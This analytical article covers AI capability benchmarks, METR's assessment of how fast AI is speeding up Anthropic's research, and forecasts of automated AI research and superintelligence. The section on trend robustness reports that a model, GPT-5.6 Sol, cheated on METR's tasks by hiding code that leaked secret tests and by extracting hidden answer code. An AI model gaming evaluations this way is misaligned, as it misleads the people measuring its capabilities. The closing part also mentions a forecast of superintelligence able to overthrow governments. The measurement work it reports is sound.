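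Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. This fits the explanation that Mythos is simply a larger model, which Wiblin also favours. The two models probably share most of their methods, since Anthropic announced them so close together, but Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which fits the rumour about its size. Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos would speed up Anthropic's later research, because Mythos had had little time to help.

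Todd thinks the jump may also have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. Public scores give some support to the second explanation. In November 2025 Opus 4.5 scored three points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. Outsiders who converted Mythos's result to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 two weeks after the Mythos announcement. So Mythos was roughly on trend for the industry as a whole. But the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent test.

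The choice of benchmarks probably matters too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools, while high scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. Opus 4.5 had a long horizon for its index score, which fits this guess because METR's tasks are also agentic. Todd expected Mythos to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, based on the link between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May, but 40 hours was far beyond the old suite's 16-hour limit.

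The remaining possibility, a real acceleration, has some support from later results, at least on Anthropic's own index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's progress over the following year. A single jump of 5.8 points would raise a year's progress by only about 40%, so other models must also have gained faster than the earlier trend. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

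Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks. The Opus models gained points at a rate of 13.6 a year from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, and 17.5 a year from then to Opus 5 in July 2026, about 1.3 times as fast. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the figures are consistent with both no acceleration and a doubling of the pace.

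### Benchmarks near their ceiling

New models score so high on many tests that the tests can barely measure further progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. When researchers published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools and the earlier models could not, so the gain is not all due to the model itself, but scores have much less room to rise than they did two years ago.

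Scores on some other tests are already at or near 100%, so they can't rise much, however much better later models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same gain in capability raises a model's score less when the model has nearly solved the test. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 98% only to 99.3%. On a 50-question test, that second increase is less than one extra correct answer, so a single ambiguous question or error in the answer key could mask it.

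Epoch AI handles this by adding harder benchmarks and letting the old ones count for little at the top of the scale. The newest models' scores therefore depend on a few hard tests. The margins of error have not grown much so far. Claude Fable 5's is about three points either way, or roughly three months of progress.

METR's suite also reached its limit, but because it had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on most of the shorter tasks, so its estimate depends on a few dozen long ones at most.

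Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the present rate. Comparing any two leading models of early 2026 on this suite was therefore close to meaningless, even though the trend over several years was clear.

### How robust is the trend?

Errors in the time horizon affect the doubling time much less than they affect the estimates for individual models. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, which widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between two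 people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected when an error affects all models alike. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's stays the same, and so does the growth rate. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the estimated two years for a hundredfold increase by only two or three months.

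ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, those people would have finished faster than a typical expert, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. New models' horizons would then be too short compared with those of old models, and true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. Only METR has the data to check this.

Cheating by the models is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's horizon depended heavily on how such runs were detected and counted.

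This matters a lot for long tasks. Suppose, for example, that a model passes six of the ten longest tasks, two of them by cheating. If METR accepts all six, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than these tasks. If it counts the two as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than these tasks. It could also discard the two runs, because the model might have solved those tasks honestly had it been unable to cheat, and the rate would then be 50%. As models find more ways to exploit a test, their measured progress will depend more on such decisions.

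### Judgment and verifiable tasks

METR added open-ended tasks from AI research in its November update because automatic scoring leaves out work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design a new evaluation that METR could use. METR's researchers reviewed the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September, giving Claude Opus 5.5 a set of conceptual arguments as one of five tasks in a preliminary evaluation.

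Automatic scoring can assess only part of some tasks, such as designing an evaluation. A program can check that the code runs and that a model's answers receive a score, but an experienced researcher has to judge whether the evaluation measures something important and whether a model could pass it without having the ability being tested. This also makes evaluation design hard to train with reinforcement learning, since METR's staff can read only a few attempts.

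Models are getting better at this task. METR's researchers rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Nobody can turn these ratings into a growth rate, because the scale has no unit and there are few tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports, and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The evidence that models are weaker at judgment than at programming is therefore stronger than the evidence that their judgment is improving more slowly.

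METR's earlier work suggests that capabilities may be rising at a similar pace even in fields where they are much lower. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found that they also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field where they are 100 times shorter than in software would be two years behind, provided it improves at the same rate. Whether it would is uncertain, because METR compared only fields whose answers could be scored, and even some programming problems, those in WeirdML V2, did not share in the recent acceleration.

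OpenAI, too, reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work.

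## Is AI already speeding up the development of its successors?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, most visibly at Anthropic. METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that persuaded METR, and the published evidence is also consistent with a considerably smaller effect.

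### How the feedback works

Researchers at an AI company use the current model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This helps them find better training methods sooner, and those methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. The new model then does more of the research, which speeds up the next improvement. People still choose the research questions and decide which results to trust. Full recursive self-improvement would require a model that could design and build its successor without them.

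A speed-up in coding produces a much smaller speed-up in this loop as a whole. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and three days to run. If AI makes the programming eight times faster, the experiment takes about 3.1 days instead of four, so the researcher gets results only 1.28 times as fast. She could run several experiments at once, but only if the company has spare chips.

Economists' production functions allow for such adjustments. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher with whom others at METR disagree, begins with this one:

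researcher's output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents assume that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they now produce eight times as much code and no more of anything else, their output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* supplies a formula for the next step:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

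Labour here means how fast the whole staff works. If everyone works 2.83 times as fast with the same chips, algorithmic progress is 1.77 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other third from larger training runs, and that AI assistance doesn't speed up the latter. Overall progress is then about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

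| What speeds up | Factor | Where the speed-up shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 | |
| A researcher's whole output | 2.8 | Half of the working time went into other tasks |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.8 | Experiments run on the same number of chips |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 | A third of progress comes from larger training runs |

The exponents are guesses, and the estimated speed-up depends on them. With Redwood Research's preferred exponent of 0.55 for labour, staff who work four times as fast would speed up overall progress 1.75 times. The speed-up would be 1.3 times with an exponent of 0.3, which Redwood also finds somewhat plausible, and 2.1 times with 0.7.

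### When the loop sustains itself

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed an economic model of whether AI's acceleration of AI research could sustain itself. In models of this type, that depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

A simplified case gives the condition in numbers. Suppose AI does all the research labour and the number of chips stays fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as much AI labour on the same chips, and by Redwood Research's formula its research speeds up by 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. Let d be the amount of research needed for the next doubling of efficiency, divided by the amount needed for the last one. The loop accelerates without further help if

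d < 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46

If one doubling takes 12 months and d is 1.3, the next takes under 11 months and the one after that under 10. If d is 1.6, the next takes about 13 months and progress gradually slows. While people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency adds less than twice the labour, so the condition is harder to meet. It would be easier to meet if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

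Progress can stay fast even if the condition fails, because developers keep adding chips. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies the effective research input by about 1.6 each year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside study of this feedback at a single company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, mostly for analysing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests,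 and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Data from unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. METR dated these models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The internal models don't fit that account. Including the most recent of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

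The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the margin of error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look larger than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort a comparison that mixes them.

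METR bases its conclusion of "around twice" on the index, on interviews, and on internal measurements that Anthropic has kept secret. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track ability in the wider world.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls this finding significant despite the study's limits. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how METR ruled out a shortage of chips for experiments, the most important obstacle in Redwood Research's formula. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic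 researchers reported "signs of life", early hints that it might soon.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR attributes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to the use of AI, though it calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Its published reasoning relies partly on ruling out the most obvious alternative, since METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the faster pace by October 2026.

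The interview evidence is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) confirms that the public version of the report omits the evidence that settled the matter for METR. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report.

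If the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, which by itself would make Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as at the old rate. Applying the same share to the figure for all developers gives a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

Speed-ups of this size require a much larger change in how fast people work. By Redwood Research's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires staff to work almost four times as fast, and a 1.3-fold speed-up requires them to work about twice as fast. Cotra's estimate is higher, but it is for a doubling of the pace of overall progress, which she thinks would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the present figure to perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty, because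 the easy discoveries have been used up faster for several months.

Her figure means that every researcher completes ten days' work in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. This is more than Anthropic would gain from having ten times as many employees. A team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, because its members have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

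### How much faster do Anthropic's researchers work?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

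Some of the work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of the engineer's time saved.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research guessed about 1.55 times, if the figure meant the speedup across everything an employee does. By October, informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji, gave an average of 12 times.

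Such estimates can be very wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools partly caused the slowdown. That is no longer a problem at Anthropic, but the trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

The question of how much AI speeds up someone's work is also ambiguous. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart of her project's tasks in one hour instead of 20 may report a 20-fold gain, although she would never have spent 20 hours on the chart. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence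 about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Randomised trials would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR began a second one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most decline, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join.

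Kwa estimates the gain from how much code people produce, not from self-reports. The formula with equal exponents gives a 2.83-fold increase in total output, and the result barely changes if coding and other work depend on each other more or less than that formula assumes. If extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would move time from coding to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved would raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, AI would make each hour about four times as productive, and their total output would rise 3.07-fold.

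The estimate relies on the weak assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. AI probably helps most with the least important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, which lowers the gain for researchers to about two.

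Longer programs can't explain most of the recent rise, though, because AI was, by Kwa's estimate, already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is a factor of about 2.5. By Redwood Research's formulas, that would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. This is well below METR's figure for October, but the code dates from the spring, when staff had weaker models, and Kwa assumes that AI helped only with code.

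### Tests with a fixed goal

Another approach is to give different models, or people using them, the same research task and compare how well they do. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Models are now much better than people at this kind of optimisation.

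AI models have less of a lead over researchers in choosing what to do next. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to what the researcher had done 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked points where the human choice was poor, the result shows improvement between models but doesn't show that they have better judgment than researchers.

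In another experiment, Claude agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in compute, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

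Public contests let outsiders follow such work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time. Each record has a date and a published method, so anyone can see who found what and whether record times are falling faster. In April 2026 METR classified the contributions of people and AI agents to the contest, to see what researchers can learn from such records about AI's effect on research. It distinguished shallow changes, which adjust an existing recipe, from new ideas. The distinction matters for the feedback loop because a developer that only adjusts its present methods will eventually run out of improvements.

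In a similar contest for small image-recognition models, two AI models improved on the starting program by about 23%, mainly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered training on small images first and larger ones later, but neither tried it. Claude Fable tried it and set a record. The gain from a new method can depend heavily on scale, so a record in such a contest does not translate directly into progress on frontier models.

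METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using a version of the NanoGPT task. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much a newer model helps a researcher. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

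The design avoids two problems in the earlier studies. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers who depend on it have no reason to avoid the study. And since everyone does the same task, participants can't inflate the result by choosing extra work that AI makes easy. However, the study measures only the difference between one model and the next, not the total benefit of AI.

The task also favours the newer model, because AI has improved most at checkable work such as speeding up a program. Even if all research labour became 1.8 times as fast while experiment compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress would be only about 38% faster by Redwood Research's formula, which is still a large gain from one change of model.

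### One company and its unpublished evidence

METR studied only Anthropic, and the industry seems to have sped up less. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 15 points a year, hardly more than the average since the first reasoning models. Public scores exclude anything other companies have not released, and the index has problems with its scale. But if AI had doubled the pace of progress at every leading developer, the index should show some of that increase by now.

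Anthropic may have been catching up, and followers can advance faster than leaders. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. These effects probably explain part of the rise, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. They explain less of the pace in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's public models were level with or ahead of OpenAI's and the company had few rivals left to learn from.

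Anthropic's own index uses internal benchmarks that competitors cannot train for, and it includes models that outsiders have never seen. But Anthropic chose the tests, which probably lean towards programming, so a doubling on this index could accompany a smaller speed-up in other abilities.

The hardest objection to answer is that readers can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of model training, and details of forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

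Confidence in the result therefore depends a good deal on METR's independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and improving capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion on it.

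Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, since investors pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. Yet its earlier public statements had played down the speed-up. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its safety policy. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

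METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold.

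## What do forecasters expect of the next one to three years, and how well have they done?

Several prominent forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect this around 2030 or later. Since early 2025, most forecasts of AI test scores and AI companies' revenue have been too low, though the companies' own leaders have tended to be slightly too optimistic. Forecasters who expected AI to have had little effect on jobs and economic output by now have been right.

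### Extending the trend

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the trend in past results. Ho and colleagues did this in autumn 2025 with the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), a trend that would bring them to 4.4 units in October 2028, or about 192 on the public index. That level is about 1.8 units above GPT-5, which is twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

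More computing power alone could hardly produce such a gain. In the Llama models, 100 times more pretraining compute raised capability by 0.77 units. At that rate, a gain of 1.8 units would take about 45,000 times more compute. The forecast therefore assumes that better methods, better data and reinforcement learning will keep contributing as they have so far.

The projected score corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks on METR's measure, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 24-hour days, because the paper's formula converts a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of ordinary working weeks. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 4,000 hours at almost the same date.

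The line has held up well in its first year. It implied a score of about 164 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. But Ho and colleagues warn that this kind of method can't predict a slowdown, because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. They also note that people would struggle to say which tasks a model two such steps beyond GPT-5 could do.

Extrapolated time horizons may also become misleading by understating what AI agents can do. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, whereas a year-long project nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If that holds for AI, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks (two weeks of work) might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough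 could take two months.

### Simulating the feedback loop

Trend lines leave out what happens once AI does much of the research that improves it. Thomas Kwa built a small model of this loop in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, and its main equation is

rate of gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% each gets 100 times as much. The exponent α weakens this effect. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so 100 times more labour per task makes research only about 2.6 times as fast on the same chips. The exponent β sets how quickly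 research gets harder as software improves.

Kwa's model also assumes that automation follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. His range for the curve's steepness implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times more effective compute. Initially, software improves fivefold a year and chips 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. In the full simulation, where research can also speed up and get harder, the median year for 99% automation is 2032.

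Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates all of the research and never chooses experiments better than people do. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A later date would require both slow automation and research that quickly gets harder. He spent about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact year. He also couldn't test the model against past data, because AI did very little research before 2025.

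The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more detailed, with 33 parameters when Kwa compared the two. He found it extremely sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing that assumption alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. The project defines an automated coder as AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

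In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) addressed this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They accepted that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, and added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They extrapolated only the gain over engineers' speed without AI. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year.

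Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers substantially slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the group's earliest, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

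METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. The group takes it to mean that Anthropic progresses 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would without it. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. The date was later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those histories.

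Few of the original histories survive this filter, so the result depends on unusual combinations of assumptions. In the typical surviving history, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's more modest view of what AI could do on its own in that area. The model gave the observation a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong, but the observation may also be too high, and METR's strongest evidence for it is secret.

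The group also used several simpler methods, shown here with the other models:

| Method | Main input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Ho and colleagues) | Benchmark scores up to 2025 | 1.8 units above GPT-5 by October 2028 |
| Eight-parameter model (METR) | Estimates of automation and of growth in chips and software | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| Filtered simulation (Lifland and colleagues) | AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in February 2027 |
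| Trend in choosing experiments (Lifland and colleagues) | Recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up | Same milestone, July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point (Lifland and colleagues) | How much more each point on the index now adds | Same milestone, July or December 2027 |
| Trend in automation levels (Lifland and colleagues) | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Same milestone, late 2027 |
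| Trend in staff speed-up (Lifland and colleagues) | Employees' estimates of their own gains | Same milestone, mid-2028 |

The agreement among the last five rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on data about one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary catch-up, their forecasts would all be too early. Kwa's date is 2032 rather than 2027 partly because his assumptions are cautious and partly because he set his parameters in February, when there was much less evidence of acceleration.

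### What experts say is missing

Large surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the exact dates mean little. The survey also predates reasoning models.

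Interviews can reveal more than a date, because experts can explain what they think AI still lacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, asked experts what stood between current systems and the automation of most mental work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes these gaps:

- work whose quality is hard to check, such as strategic decisions
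- tasks that take people a long time
- messy settings with other people and unexpected obstacles
- reliability, including knowing when an answer may be wrong
- learning on the job
- original ideas

AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that scaling up language models will be enough, so the list doesn't just reflect sceptics' views. AI has since made progress on some of the shortcomings it describes. AISI used METR's old doubling time of seven months and expected AI to manage month-long tasks by 2030. If the current trend continued from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, it would reach a working month of 170 hours in spring 2027. Most of the experts also called the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Difficulties with messy settings and learning on the job look more likely to last, and forecasters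 who expect slower progress now base their case mainly on obstacles like these.

### Named forecasts and the assumptions behind them

OpenAI's official target is a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced it in October 2025 and said the company might completely fail to meet it. A target like this shows what a company is working towards and also helps attract staff and investors. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all but considers it unlikely to come true.

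Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. His forecast depends mainly on the assumption that AI research resembles mathematics, in that a computer can check enough of the results for models to improve quickly.

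Patel still argues that models learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His forecast assumes only that AI will first become good at AI research and then find ways around its other weaknesses. Someone who doubts that AI will find those ways can accept most of his evidence and still reject the date he predicts.

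Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more alarmed about the near term. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. These revisions soon became general news. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

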